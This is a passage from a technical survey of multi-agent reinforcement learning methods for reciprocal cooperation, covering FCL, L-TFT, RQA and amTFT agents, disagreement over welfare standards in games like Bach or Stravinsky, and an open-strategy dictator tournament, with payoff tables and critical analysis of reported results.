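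After a defection by player j, the others punish it for

K = ⌈(V^d − V^c)/(V^c − V^r)⌉

rounds, where V^d, V^c and V^r are j's payoffs from defecting, from cooperating and from being punished, and the brackets mean rounding up. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, K = (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1. The defector then gets 5 and 1, an average of 3, which is exactly what it would have earned by cooperating. Chicken produces the same tie. This probably explains why Jacq and colleagues found that adding one more round of punishment made the agent much more robust against selfish learners. With K = 2, the defector's average falls to 2.33.

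With the extra round, punishment can continue long after a partner starts cooperating. In the detailed pseudocode that Jacq and colleagues published in September 2019, the agent keeps checking for defections during a punishment, and each one adds another K rounds. With K = 1, the agent plays tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since a single cooperative move ends the punishment. With K = 2, a partner that has defected 50 times in a row faces 51 more rounds of punishment even if it cooperates from then on. A selfish learner that tries cooperation for a few of those rounds will see no benefit from it.

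According to the theorem, FCL is a learning equilibrium for repeated symmetric games. The experiments covered four small payoff tables and four grid games, with 20 runs each. In these games, neither a selfish Q-learner nor a selfish policy-gradient learner earned more against FCL than another FCL agent did. Morri and colleagues interpret these results to mean that FCL mostly prevents exploitation but gets a selfish learner to cooperate only when several FCL agents act together.

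A selfish Q-learner learned to share when it faced two FCL agents in a game where three players can share a cake, rob it or poison it. If all three share, each gets a third. A lone robber gets half, but instead loses half a point if the other two both poison the cake.

FCL relies on a lot of coordination. Jacq and colleagues acknowledge that agents unable to communicate would have to work out whether a deviation came from exploration or selfishness. They also assume that no two players start defecting at the same time.

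### Testing whether the partner is learning to cooperate

*Towards cooperation in learning games* (Clifton and Riché, 2020) replaces the shared exploration schedule with a statistical test. Its agent, learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT), observes its partner's actions and rewards but must infer from the actions whether the partner is following a cooperative learning algorithm. If the partner's behavior departs persistently from how a cooperative learner would behave at that stage of training, L-TFT counts this as defection.

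The agent learns two policies using standard deep Q-learning. The cooperative policy maximises a welfare function, which ranks joint outcomes. In the experiments, this function was the sum of the rewards. The punishment policy minimises the partner's reward. The agents explore by choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ). The temperature τ starts high, which makes choices nearly random, and falls to a low minimum.

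The partner's starting temperature is unknown, so the agent tries several values and keeps the one that best fits the partner's actions. It then compares a model of the partner as a cooperative learner with this temperature against a neural network trained to predict the partner's actions without any assumptions about the partner's goals. If the neural network predicts recent actions clearly better, the partner is probably not learning to cooperate.

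Suppose the cooperative action is worth 1 point more than defection to a learner that maximises the sum. This learner still defects in 27 per cent of rounds at τ = 1, but in only 1 per cent at τ = 0.22. If a partner defects in 6 of 20 rounds, the flexible model, which has learned to predict a 30 per cent defection rate, fits those moves barely better than the cooperative model does at τ = 1. At τ = 0.22, the flexible model makes the same moves several million times as likely as the cooperative model does. The agent can therefore excuse a defection rate early in training that it would punish later.

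Since the data are noisy, the agent resamples its recent observations many times at the end of each 20-step episode and calculates how much better the cooperative model does in each sample. It punishes for one episode if the qth percentile of these differences, averaged over several episodes, is below zero. This requires the cooperative model to do worse in nearly all the samples if q = 0.95, but in just over half if q = 0.55.

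In Coins, Clifton and Riché had to treat actions of nearly equal value as equally good. Otherwise, at low temperatures, the cooperative model would have predicted one route to a coin with near certainty, and the agent would have punished partners for taking another.

Two copies of L-TFT learned to cooperate in both the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins. L-TFT punished a selfish learner effectively, but lost a lot of reward itself in doing so. Clifton and Riché also built an exploiter that simulates the test on its own behaviour and defects only when it expects to pass. L-TFT still ended up in mutual cooperation with an exploiter that knew the correct q.

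The exploiter can gain during learning, as the average payoffs over the first 4,000 steps of the Prisoner's Dilemma show. In this version, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per step and mutual defection gives −2.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| L-TFT (q = 0.95) with a copy | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| L-TFT (q = 0.55) with a copy | −1.28 | −1.20 |
| L-TFT (q = 0.95) with an exploiter that assumes 0.95 | −1.41 | −0.98 |
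| L-TFT (q = 0.55) with an exploiter that assumes 0.95 | −0.91 | −1.81 |

A sensitive test lowers cooperators' payoffs more than a lenient test does, but it severely punishes an exploiter that expects a lenient test. Clifton and Riché calculated an equilibrium for designers choosing among these agents. One designer uses q = 0.95 in 88 per cent of cases and q = 0.55 in the rest, while the other deploys an exploiter 12 per cent of the time. These percentages are uncertain because they depend on payoff differences as small as 0.07, and the standard errors are as large as 0.1.

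Two amTFT agents can get stuck punishing each other in turn. L-TFT avoids this by having each agent announce when it is punishing. The other agent then cooperates and does not count the punishment as defection. But L-TFT does not check whether these announcements are true, so a partner that always claimed to be punishing could defect at every step without being punished.

The agent must also know its partner's rewards, which Clifton and Riché consider perhaps their most restrictive assumption. A designer could misstate its agent's rewards to obtain a better deal, much as player 2 does in Brafman and Tennenholtz's game B.

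### The partner's interests, estimated from one's own

Reciprocal Q-Augmentation (RQA), which Morri and colleagues published in October 2026, requires no communication between the players. The agent sees the state and both players' actions, but only its own reward. It estimates its partner's interests from the reward it would receive if their roles were reversed.

The agent first learns a model of how its partner responds. A recurrent network summarises the history of states and actions, and a second network turns the summary into a short list of numbers, z, that describes the partner's current behaviour. A third network, called the conjecture and written γ(a_i, s, z), predicts the partner's action in state s for each action a_i the agent might take. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises sudden changes in z, since a partner's way of playing usually changes gradually.

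The agent also learns an ordinary Q function for its own reward, Q_i(s, own action, partner's action), and combines it with the conjecture in two ways:

Q^C = Q_i(s, a_i, a_j) + α^C · Q_i(s, γ(a_i, s, z), a_i)

Q^D = Q_i(s, a_i, a_j) − α^D · Q_i(s, γ(a_i, s, z), a_i)

The second term is the value the agent would expect if the actions were swapped, so that it took the action it predicts for its partner and the partner took a_i. Adding this term makes the agent favour actions that would be good for someone in the partner's position, and subtracting it makes the agent favour actions that would hurt them. The weights α^C and α^D set how much the term counts. The agent trains one policy on Q^C and another on Q^D.

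The Prisoner's Dilemma in Morri and colleagues' experiments has payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose that in a single round the agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability p, whatever the agent itself does. Cooperating instead of defecting lowers the agent's expected payoff from 1 + 3p to 3p, a loss of 1, and raises the swapped term from 1 − p to 4 − p, a gain of 3. Under Q^C, the agent therefore prefers to cooperate whenever α^C is above 1/3, even when p is 0. This makes the cooperative policy easy to exploit, so the agent needs a rule for switching away from it.

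Morri and colleagues add the swapped term to soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that trains a policy using two learned Q functions. One of their training formulas averages over the partner's actual policy, which the agent is not supposed to know. An implementation could avoid this by averaging over the conjecture instead.

### Measuring the agent's own loss

After each step, the agent compares the value it got with the value it would expect if the partner followed the agent's own cooperative policy π^C:

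δ_t = Σ_a π^C(a | s) · Q^C(s, a_i, a) − Q^C(s, a_i, a_j).

The agent adds δ_t to a running sum G that cannot fall below zero. When G passes a threshold, the agent resets G, plays its punishing policy for K steps without updating G, and then cooperates again. This is a simpler version of amTFT's switching rule.

The swapped term in Q^C depends on the predicted response and the agent's own action, but not on the partner's actual action. It therefore appears in both halves of δ and cancels out, leaving only the agent's own Q function. As a result, δ measures how much the agent lost from the partner's action, whereas amTFT's debit measures how much the partner gained. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent loses 3 points when the partner defects, and the partner gains 1. In Crandall's electricity grid, the task that earned one player 5.7 by blocking a task worth 20.2 would count as 20.2.

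RQA measures its own loss, so it can detect harm from a partner that gains nothing by it. amTFT does not respond to such harm, whether it is spiteful or accidental. RQA responds to both, which is a drawback when partners are still learning, because beginners do a lot of harm without profiting from it.

The measure is also a poor guide to how long a punishment should last. If an offence gains the partner 10 points and each step of punishment takes away 2, the agent has to punish for more than five steps to deter the offence. The agent has no estimate of either number, and the designer has to choose a fixed value for K.

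A third consequence is that when two switching agents face each other, alternating punishments are more likely with RQA than with amTFT. An amTFT agent does not retaliate against a punishment from which the punisher gains nothing, whereas an RQA agent counts every effective punishment as an offence because it causes a loss. Morri and colleagues' self-play tests did not cover this, because both agents used only the cooperative policy.

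RQA handles luck better than CCC, although both agents track their own welfare. In risky Pong, a CCC agent has to wait until it loses points, while an RQA agent with an accurate Q function would register the expected loss of 2 as soon as its partner played the winning shot.

The rule does not explicitly test whether a partner is exploring, but the comparison with π^C provides some tolerance. If the agent's cooperative policy still defects with probability e and the partner defects with probability d, the average of δ is 3(d − e), counting only the current round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. When the partner defects less often than π^C would, G tends to fall back towards zero. Early in training, when π^C is nearly random, the agent tolerates a nearly random partner, and it becomes stricter as π^C improves.

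This tolerance suits a partner that learns at about the same speed, but a slower one will look like a defector. If π^C becomes fully cooperative, e is zero and G never falls between punishments, so occasional slips add up until they trigger a punishment, however far apart they are.

### Results against a selfish learner

Morri and colleagues tested RQA in three small games. In the Stag Hunt, two players get 4 each if they hunt together. If only one hunts, the hunter gets −1 and the other, who forages, gets 3. Hunting is the best reply to a hunter, so the players only need to coordinate. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a whole number from 2 to 10. If the numbers differ, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. Two players who both name 10 get 10 each, but either could get 11 by naming 9. The same incentive to undercut exists at every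 shared number above 2, so in equilibrium both players name 2.

When both players used the cooperative policy, RQA reached the best total in all three games, ahead of six standard algorithms, including QMIX, which trains on the players' combined reward.

The harder test paired RQA with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, which here learned only from its own reward. In the "trained beforehand" version, the RQA agent learned its two policies in self-play and then kept them fixed, like the amTFT teacher in Coins. In the other version, it learned both policies while playing against PPO. The table gives the two players' combined payoff, except where it lists their payoffs separately.

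| Pairing | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Traveler's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Two PPO learners | 2 | 4 | 14 ± 4 |
| RQA that always cooperates, and PPO | 0.7 and 3.7 | 2.9 and 3.8 | 4.9 and 8.5 |
| Switching RQA trained beforehand, with PPO | 5.99 | 8.00 | 19.3 ± 1.7 |
| Switching RQA learning alongside PPO | 5.99 | 7.98 | 16.8 ± 2.9 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, PPO clearly exploited the agent that always cooperated. With switching, the two players instead reached a total of 5.99. Any result other than mutual cooperation has a total of at most 4, so both players cooperated in at least 99.5 per cent of rounds. Switching also worked when both sides started learning together. This is the study's most important result, because the RQA agent had no finished cooperative policy to judge its partner by.

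The evidence from the Traveler's Dilemma is weaker. The two players' payoffs always add up to twice the lower number, so the lower number averaged 7 with two PPO learners, 8.4 when RQA learned alongside PPO and 9.65 when RQA had trained beforehand. The spreads for the first two overlap considerably. Undercutting by one lowers the other player's payoff by 3 points and raises the undercutter's by only 1, but a partner can undercut in many ways, including by lowering its number a little at a time.

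The study tested the switching agent against a learner that responds to incentives, as was done with amTFT in Coins. It did not include a steady defector or an exploiter designed, like Clifton and Riché's, to stay just below the threshold.

### CleanUp-Lite

The fourth game, CleanUp-Lite, comes from work published in 2025 on agents that take each other's learning into account. Two players move around a 4×5 grid with an orchard on one side and a river on the other. Picking an apple earns 1 point. Dirt keeps appearing in the river, and the more there is, the fewer apples grow. Cleaning the river earns no points. A player can also zap the other from up to two squares away, which puts the zapped player out of action for five rounds.

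When both agents used the cooperative policy, RQA achieved the highest total reward of all the algorithms and split it almost equally between the two agents. QMIX also achieved a high total, but one agent got much more of it than the other.

Against PPO, switching no longer helped. The apples and dirt in the table are what the PPO player picked and cleaned.

| Pairing | Total reward | Apples | Dirt |
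|---|---|---|---|
| Two PPO learners | 14 ± 5 | 40 ± 40 | 160 ± 40 |
| RQA that always cooperates, with PPO | 18 ± 5 | 100 ± 60 | 160 ± 90 |
| Switching RQA, with PPO | 16 ± 2 | 80 ± 29 | 189 ± 22 |

Each figure comes from only five runs. If the spreads are standard deviations between runs, the 2-point difference between the two RQA versions has a standard error of about 2.4, so the experiment cannot show which is better. The 4-point lead over two PPO learners is also only about 1.3 standard errors.

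The agents' behaviour changed. The switching agent attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, compared with 31,000 for the version that always cooperated with PPO and 11,000 in cooperative self-play. PPO cleaned somewhat more dirt when it faced the switching agent, which is consistent with the punishment working. But a zapped player cannot clean, so the punishment also reduces the supply of apples for both players. Morri and colleagues conclude that switching may be of limited use where players mainly need to coordinate.

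Measuring one's own loss may add to the problem. The most productive arrangement in CleanUp-Lite may be for one player to clean while the other picks apples. An RQA agent that cleans could count a loss whenever its partner picks an apple the agent might have had, and punish the partner for doing its part.

### Similar roles and two players

The swapped term works only if the agent's own Q function provides useful information about the partner's interests. According to Morri and colleagues, the players need the same actions and the same kind of game, but their payoffs can differ. They tested this by giving the second player in the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 9, 7, −2 and −4, and two RQA agents again reached the best total. By the single-round calculation above, the first player prefers cooperation when α^C exceeds 1/3 and the second when it exceeds 2/11. Each misjudges how much the other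 gains, but both still estimate that cooperating raises the other's payoff more than it lowers their own.

The method could go badly wrong if the players want different things. In Wang and colleagues' Apple-Pear game, one player prefers apples and the other prefers pears. If the player who prefers apples assumed its partner did too, it would leave the apples for its partner and take the pears, which is the worst way to divide the fruit.

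The formula as printed raises a further difficulty in games played on a map, because it swaps the players' actions but leaves the state unchanged. If the agent stands in the orchard and its partner stands by the river, the swapped term describes the agent copying its partner's move while still in the orchard. This may have little to do with what the partner gains by cleaning. A version for such games could also swap the players' positions.

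With three or more players, the agent would need a conjecture for each partner and a way to divide its losses among them. Tang and colleagues offer one approach to dividing the losses, in which agents judge each player's action while holding everyone else's fixed. But each agent trains its defection detector and freezes it before learning how to play, so the standard for defection no longer changes while the policies develop. Morri and colleagues leave extending RQA to larger groups for future work.

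## Partners that disagree about what counts as cooperation

Two agents can know each other's payoffs exactly and still disagree about which outcome counts as cooperation. The amTFT agent, the CCC agent, and Wang and colleagues' matching agent all aim for the highest total payoff. Another designer, with equally good intentions, might build an agent that aims for equal payoffs instead. If that agent plays with one that aims for the highest total, each may treat the other as a defector.

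In *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a working draft from March 2021, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues compare agents that disagree about what counts as cooperation to the negotiators in a 1956 essay by the economist Thomas Schelling. In the essay, a board of directors has authorised the buyer of a house to pay at most $16,000. If the seller has made a binding commitment to accept no less than $19,000, there is no sale, even if both would have preferred a price in between to no sale. A trained agent's policy contains a similar commitment, which its designer may not discover until the agent meets another with an incompatible one.

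### One game, several fair outcomes

The simplest example is a version of the game Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players each choose a concert and get nothing unless they choose the same one.

| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, nobody can gain by cheating. The players only have to agree on a concert, but player 1 prefers Bach and player 2 prefers Stravinsky. Suppose they use a shared random signal to choose Bach with probability x and Stravinsky otherwise. Player 1 then expects 2 + 2x and player 2 expects 2 − x. Three common welfare functions recommend three different values of x:

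- The sum of the payoffs is 4 + x, which is highest at x = 1, so the players should always choose Bach.
- The worse-off player's payoff is 2 − x, which is highest at x = 0, so they should always choose Stravinsky.
- The product of the payoffs is 4 + 2x − 2x², which is highest at x = 1/2, so they should toss a coin. They then expect 3 and 1.5.

The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximizes this product. In general, the factors are the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement, which is 0 for both here. The coin toss is needed to choose between the concerts because both have a product of 4. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that this solution requires a convex set of outcomes, meaning that any mixture of two attainable outcomes is also attainable. In a repeated game, the players can get the same average payoffs without a coin by alternating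 between the concerts.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, another standard rule, gives each player the same fraction of its maximum possible payoff. Here it also selects the coin toss, which gives each player three quarters of its maximum. The two rules differ in an example from Garrido-Merchán, where a risk-neutral agent divides a pie with a risk-averse agent whose utility is the square root of its share. Maximising the product of their utilities gives the risk-neutral agent 0.667 of the pie, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives it 0.618. Garrido-Merchán describes choosing between the rules as a choice of axiom rather than of optimiser, so a better learning algorithm cannot settle it.

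The outcomes favoured by the sum and by the worse-off player's payoff also depend on the units in which the designers measure rewards. Multiplying player 2's payoffs by ten makes Bach worth 4 to player 1 and 10 to player 2, and Stravinsky worth 2 and 20. The sum now favours Stravinsky and the worse-off player's payoff favours Bach, instead of the reverse. The product still favours a coin toss, because multiplying one player's payoffs by a constant multiplies every product by the same constant. This result would not hold under a more complicated rescaling, such as taking logarithms. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) addresses such cases with a mediator that knows only the direction in which each agent most wants to move the joint decision.

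Maximizing the product can also lower a player's expected payoff when no outcome has become worse for anyone. Suppose Bach becomes worth 6 to player 1 and nothing else changes. Maximizing the product now means choosing Bach three quarters of the time, and player 2's expected payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.25. Stastny and colleagues list the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule among those that avoid this problem, but it also lowers player 2's payoff here, to 1.43. The rule is guaranteed to avoid the problem only if each player's best possible payoff stays the same.

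### Why symmetric games hide the problem

Stastny and colleagues call a game a bargaining problem if it has several equilibria that the players rank differently, none of which can be improved for one player without hurting the other. Some bargaining problems are easy. If one concert were worth 3 to the first player and 2 to the second, and the other concert were worth the reverse, choosing by a fair coin would give each player 2.5 on average. The coin flip would be the best choice under every impartial welfare function, meaning one that ignores which player is which. FCL agents, which take turns in the cooperative roles, rely on this property of symmetric games.

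The Prisoner's Dilemma and standard Coins are also symmetric, with one obvious form of cooperation. Separately trained amTFT agents could therefore cooperate in Coins without being told which fair outcome to aim for. Tests against copies don't reveal the problem either, because a copy has the same standard for cooperation. *The Multi-Agent Minefield* tests 15 frontier language models against copies of themselves and defines the best outcome as the one with the highest sum of payoffs.

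In asymmetric games, impartiality rules out some outcomes but may leave several. Suppose one equilibrium pays player 1 15 and player 2 10, while another pays them 1 and 11. The first has a higher sum, product and minimum payoff, so player 2 cannot defend insisting on the second as fair. But in the concert game, each player can defend its preferred outcome with a reasonable principle.

### Tit-for-tat agents with different standards

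Stastny and colleagues generalised amTFT so that its cooperative policy can maximise any welfare function. They compared agents trained on the sum with agents trained on an inequality-averse standard,

V₁ + V₂ − β·E|e₁ − e₂|,

where e₁ and e₂ are running totals of the players' recent rewards and β sets how much inequality counts. If only the current round counts, Bach is worth 5 − 3β and Stravinsky 4, so this standard favours Stravinsky when β is above 1/3. Below, it is called the equality standard.

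These agents compute debits without rollouts and punish by minimising the partner's reward. The concert game requires this harsher punishment because a purely selfish agent would go to whichever concert its partner attends.

The March draft gives the average payoffs per step from 40 training runs. Cross-play, unlike self-play, pairs two policies from separate runs.

| Standards in the concert game | Player 1 | Player 2 |
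|---|---|---|
| Sum with sum, self-play | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Sum with sum, cross-play | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Equality with equality, self-play | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Equality with equality, cross-play | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Sum with equality, cross-play | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Agents that share a standard for cooperation lose almost nothing when they have trained separately. When their standards differ, they never attend the same concert, even though both would be better off attending either one together.

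This result can occur without punishment. Suppose player 1 goes to Bach and player 2 to Stravinsky. Player 2 gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have got at Bach, so player 1 records a debit of −1, which counts in player 2's favour. Player 2 likewise records a debit of −2 for player 1. Each agent treats the other as a cooperator that keeps losing payoff by mistake, and neither has a rule that would make it try the other concert.

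LOLA, which the next section covers, has no explicit welfare function, but separate training runs settle on different concerts and fail in cross-play too.

### Asymmetric Coins

Stastny and colleagues also designed a version of Coins in which disagreement does lead to punishment. Two coins appear on the grid at a time. The players can collect a Cooperation coin only by moving onto it together, while only the player of the matching colour can collect a Disagreement coin. The players' total reward is highest if they always take the Cooperation coin, but one of them then benefits more. Under an equality standard, the other player may occasionally take a Disagreement coin as compensation.

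An agent trained on the sum of both players' rewards does not account for compensation. When its partner takes a Disagreement coin, the agent adds to the debit the immediate gain that the cooperative policy would not have produced. Stastny and colleagues observed that their agents classified such actions as defection and punished them. An agent can punish by waiting instead of collecting coins, and perfect punishment leaves both players with nothing.

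Comparing results between games requires a score that favours neither standard. For each standard, Stastny and colleagues calculate the share of the possible improvement over complete failure that the players achieved, and take the higher of the two figures. In the concert game, for example, always choosing Stravinsky achieves 80 per cent by the sum and 100 per cent by equality, so it scores 1. A high score therefore means that the players did well by at least one standard, but does not show which player benefited.

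### Agents that accept several standards

To deal with disagreement, Stastny and colleagues built an agent that holds a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. It starts with one of them and, when its partner departs from the corresponding cooperative policy, proceeds in two stages:

1. If the partner seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent draws a new one at random from its own set.
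2. If the partner seems to be defecting, the agent punishes it as an ordinary amTFT agent would.

The agent checks for disagreement before punishing, so it does not punish its partner merely for having a different idea of fairness. The table gives the cross-play scores in asymmetric Coins.

| | Second player accepts only the sum | Second player accepts only equality | Second player accepts both |
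|---|---|---|---|
| First player accepts only the sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| First player accepts only equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| First player accepts both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the first player accepts only the sum as a standard and the second accepts only equality, the score is 0.12. It rises to 0.69 if the second player accepts both standards, and to 0.91 if the first player does.

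If the players swap standards, so that the first follows equality and the second the sum, the score is 0.92, although they still disagree. This is probably because the first player benefits more from the Cooperation coins. Under equality, it is therefore willing to let the second player take compensation, but the second player, following the sum, does not ask for any. With the standards reversed, the second player takes compensation that the first regards as theft. Disagreement in this game therefore seems to do serious harm only when each player claims more than the other will concede. In the concert game, conceding too much is just as bad, because two players who each go to the other's favourite concert still miss each other.

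The table does not fully support the argument by Stastny and colleagues that adding standards to an agent's set can only help the players or leave them no worse off. When the first player insists on the sum, a second player that accepts both standards achieves 0.69, compared with 0.82 for one that accepts only the sum. When the second player insists on the sum, a first player that accepts both achieves 0.85, compared with 0.92 for one that accepts only equality. Some of these differences may be noise, but flexibility does have a drawback, because the agent may start with the wrong standard, take time to notice the disagreement and then draw the wrong one again.

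If two flexible agents hold the same two standards and each repeatedly picks one at random, independently of the other, they match half of the time, so on average they fail once before they agree. If they hold the same ten standards, they fail nine times on average. If each holds ten but they share only one, they fail 99 times on average. Stastny and colleagues therefore suggest that an agent with many standards should favour those its partner is most likely to hold.

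A partner whose standard is not in the set may still look like a defector. A selfish partner can imitate whichever standard in the set benefits it most, and the agent will mistake this for honest disagreement.

### When it pays to insist

The March draft examines this kind of exploitation with a simple protocol for the concert game. Before play, each agent announces the standards it accepts. If the sets overlap, the agents follow a standard drawn at random from the overlap. Otherwise, each plays its own favourite. An agent that accepts only its partner's favourite never does better than one that accepts both, so each designer effectively chooses between an agent that accepts only its own favourite and one that accepts both.

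| | Player 2 insists on equality | Player 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 insists on the sum | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Player 1 accepts both | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

This is a game of Chicken, in which insisting corresponds to driving straight and accepting both to swerving. Two flexible agents toss a coin and get 3 and 1.5, the payoffs that the product recommends. But each designer can then do better by removing the other's favourite from its agent's set. Player 1 would get 4 instead of 3, or player 2 would get 2 instead of 1.5. If both designers do this, both agents get nothing. (The draft's text gives 1 and 0.3 for this case, but its table gives 0 and 0. Either way, the game is Chicken.)

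Player 1 does better by insisting only if player 2 insists with probability below 1/3. If that probability is y, player 1 expects 4(1 − y) from insisting and 3 − y from accepting both. Player 2 has the same threshold. In one equilibrium, each player insists a third of the time, so one pairing in nine ends in deadlock and the expected payoffs fall to 2.67 for player 1 and 1.33 for player 2.

This problem does not arise in pure coordination games, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on. The players do not care which option they choose, so an agent loses nothing by accepting both.

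Changing how often the agents draw each standard does not remove the conflict. Suppose both agents accept both standards, but player 1's agent draws the sum nine times out of ten while player 2's draws evenly. They still match half of the time, but nine matches out of ten are on Bach, so after agreeing they average 3.8 and 1.1. If player 2's designer responds by having its agent draw equality nine times out of ten, matches are again split evenly between the two standards, but only 18 per cent of draws match, so the agents fail 4.6 times on average before they agree, instead of once.

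### Must a robust agent be exploitable?

Stastny and colleagues argue that this trade-off is fundamental and would remain even if the agents could communicate perfectly. Their argument applies as follows to the concert game when player 1 insists on Bach and player 2 insists on Stravinsky.

1. Each agent's policy belongs to an equilibrium that maximises its own welfare function. Player 1's belongs to one in which both go to Bach, and player 2's to one in which both go to Stravinsky.
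2. Player 1 gets 2 in the Stravinsky equilibrium. If it could get more than 2 by insisting on Bach against player 2's policy, it would do so, and Stravinsky would not be an equilibrium. It therefore gets at most 2 when the two agents meet.
3. By the same reasoning, player 2 gets at most 1, its payoff in the Bach equilibrium.
4. An agent that lets an insisting partner get more than this limit is more robust, but gives its partner a reason to insist.

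The limit of 2 and 1 is two thirds of what a coin toss would give, so the agents must lose at least a third of that gain. They could reach the limit by alternating between the concerts but going to different ones in every third round, but the trained agents got nothing.

Stastny and colleagues state the bound more generally, claiming that in cross-play neither player can get more than the lower of its payoffs in the two equilibria. This does not follow from their premises. In equilibrium, a player can't get more against its partner's policy than its payoff in the equilibrium that policy comes from, but that payoff is not always the lower of the two.

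In one counterexample, each player starts by conceding. Player 1 follows the Stravinsky equilibrium and player 2 the Bach equilibrium, so they go to different concerts in the first round. Under a rule in both policies, the players alternate between the concerts after a first-round mismatch. Over a long game they average almost 3 and 1.5, above the supposed maximum of 2 and 1. Both policies are still in equilibrium, because deliberately triggering the rule would lower player 2's average payoff per round from 2 to 1.5 and player 1's from 4 to 3. The bound does hold when each player insists on its own favourite, which is the case that matters most for exploitation.

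Flexible agents are also exploitable only in a narrow sense. A flexible agent can be part of an equilibrium in the announcement game, since accepting both standards is a best reply to a partner that insists on one. But two flexible agents are not in equilibrium under this protocol, because each designer would gain by making its agent insist. The loss from being exploited is also limited, since a flexible player 2 gets 1 against an insisting partner, while an inflexible one gets 0. Stastny and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable to deploy flexible agents despite the risk.

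A designer could also make insistence unprofitable by conceding only some of the time. Suppose player 2's agent tosses a coin with flexible partners but goes along with a partner that insists on Bach in only three quarters of games. The insistent partner averages 0.75 × 4 = 3, the same as it would get by being flexible, and it gets slightly less if the agent concedes a little less often. Player 2's agent gets 0.75 instead of 1 from a partner that insists anyway. Player 1's agent can use the same rate against a partner that insists on Stravinsky, which lowers its own payoff from 2 to 1.5. This works only if the other designer knows about the rule when choosing a policy and both sides regard the coin toss as the fair reference point. If they disagree about that, each may see the other's partial refusal as unfair, and the original problem returns.

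### Enforcers that punish each other over a third party

Agents can fully agree on how to divide the gains and still disagree about whom to punish. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) studies this with strategies written in plain English. One player, the dictator, has 60 points and either splits them equally with a recipient or takes them all. The dictator first sees the recipient's strategy, and a language model reads both strategies to determine what the dictator's requires. Each player in a pair takes both roles. A player's utility from v points is ln(1 + v), so each additional point is worth less, and splitting the points gives a higher total utility than taking them all.

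Among the nine strategies in the tournament, the three that finished at the top all cooperate conditionally:

- Mirror shares with a recipient if the recipient would share with it.
- Cooperation coalition shares with cooperators, but takes from defectors and also from anyone who shares unconditionally, because unconditional sharing keeps defectors in business.
- Chivalry treats each recipient as that recipient would treat an unconditional cooperator, so it takes from anyone who would exploit the innocent.

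Under both Cooperation coalition and Chivalry, cooperators should share and defectors should go without. But Chivalry shares with unconditional cooperators while Cooperation coalition takes from them, and each punishes agents that do what the other does. When the two meet, each therefore takes everything, even if no unconditional cooperator is present. Their combined utility over the two rounds is 8.2 instead of 13.7, a loss of 40 per cent.

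The disagreement has little effect on how well a whole population does. Glass simulated populations in which successful strategies become more common. With strong selection, about 80 per cent of random starting populations ended up with Cooperation coalition and almost no unconditional cooperators. The rest ended up with Chivalry and the unconditional cooperators it protects. Total welfare differed by only 0.3 per cent between the two outcomes. The disagreement ended because one side nearly died out, which doesn't help two agents already deployed with incompatible rules.

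Mirror stayed out of the feud because it considers only how a partner would treat Mirror itself. Like amTFT and CCC, it ignores how its partners treat others. It shared with both enforcers and finished first, though only 0.05 points ahead of Cooperation coalition.

These strategies are short documents, not trained policies, and their ranking depends on which nine took part. The language model's judgements were fairly stable, as two other models agreed with it on 96 and 98 per cent of decisions. Most disagreements were about borderline judgements of which strategies deserve punishment.

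The feud causes such large losses partly because a dictator can only share equally or take everything. Glass estimates that intermediate choices would reduce these losses by more than a factor of ten. For example, a dictator could show disapproval by giving 20 points instead of 30. This would lower the recipient's utility by 0.39 and the pair's total by only 0.11, whereas taking everything lowers the total by 2.76.

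## Reciprocity that emerges from training, up to language models

An amTFT agent reciprocates because its designer wrote a rule for switching between a cooperative and a defecting policy. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) argued that coding reciprocity by hand makes such agents less general, and they wanted a single policy to learn it through training. Plain self-play rarely produces reciprocity, so researchers have changed the training. Some have added a reward for reciprocating. Others, including Foerster and colleagues, keep the agent selfish but make it take account of how its partner will learn.

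### A reward for matching the partner

Eccles and colleagues train two types of agent together. An innovator learns only from the game's own rewards. An imitator gets an additional reward,

−(N_imitator − N_innovator)²,

where N, the agent's "niceness", measures how much its recent actions have helped or harmed the other. The imitator loses reward if it is harsher than the innovator and also if it is kinder, so it learns to answer help with help and harm with harm within the same game. This gives the innovator a selfish reason to help.

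In Coins, N can count recent thefts, giving older ones less weight. For games without an obvious measure, the imitator trains a network to predict its own future reward from the innovator's states and actions. An action's niceness is Q − V, the amount by which it changes that prediction. The imitator then applies the same network to its own actions, assuming they affect the innovator the same way. Like the swapped term in RQA, this requires players in similar roles. In Coins, the researchers had to swap the colours in the innovator's view of the board.

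The network learned sensible ratings. It rated the theft of the imitator's coin at −0.35 on average, and its ratings were within 0.01 of zero when the innovator took its own coin or none. The imitator loses 2 points in a theft, but the network probably already predicts the theft by the time the innovator is next to the coin. It also rated steps towards the imitator's coins negatively.

With either measure, the pair earned more than two selfish learners in Coins but did not reach amTFT's near-perfect cooperation. Eccles and colleagues think amTFT does better because it switches between two sharply different policies, which makes its response easier for a partner to learn from.

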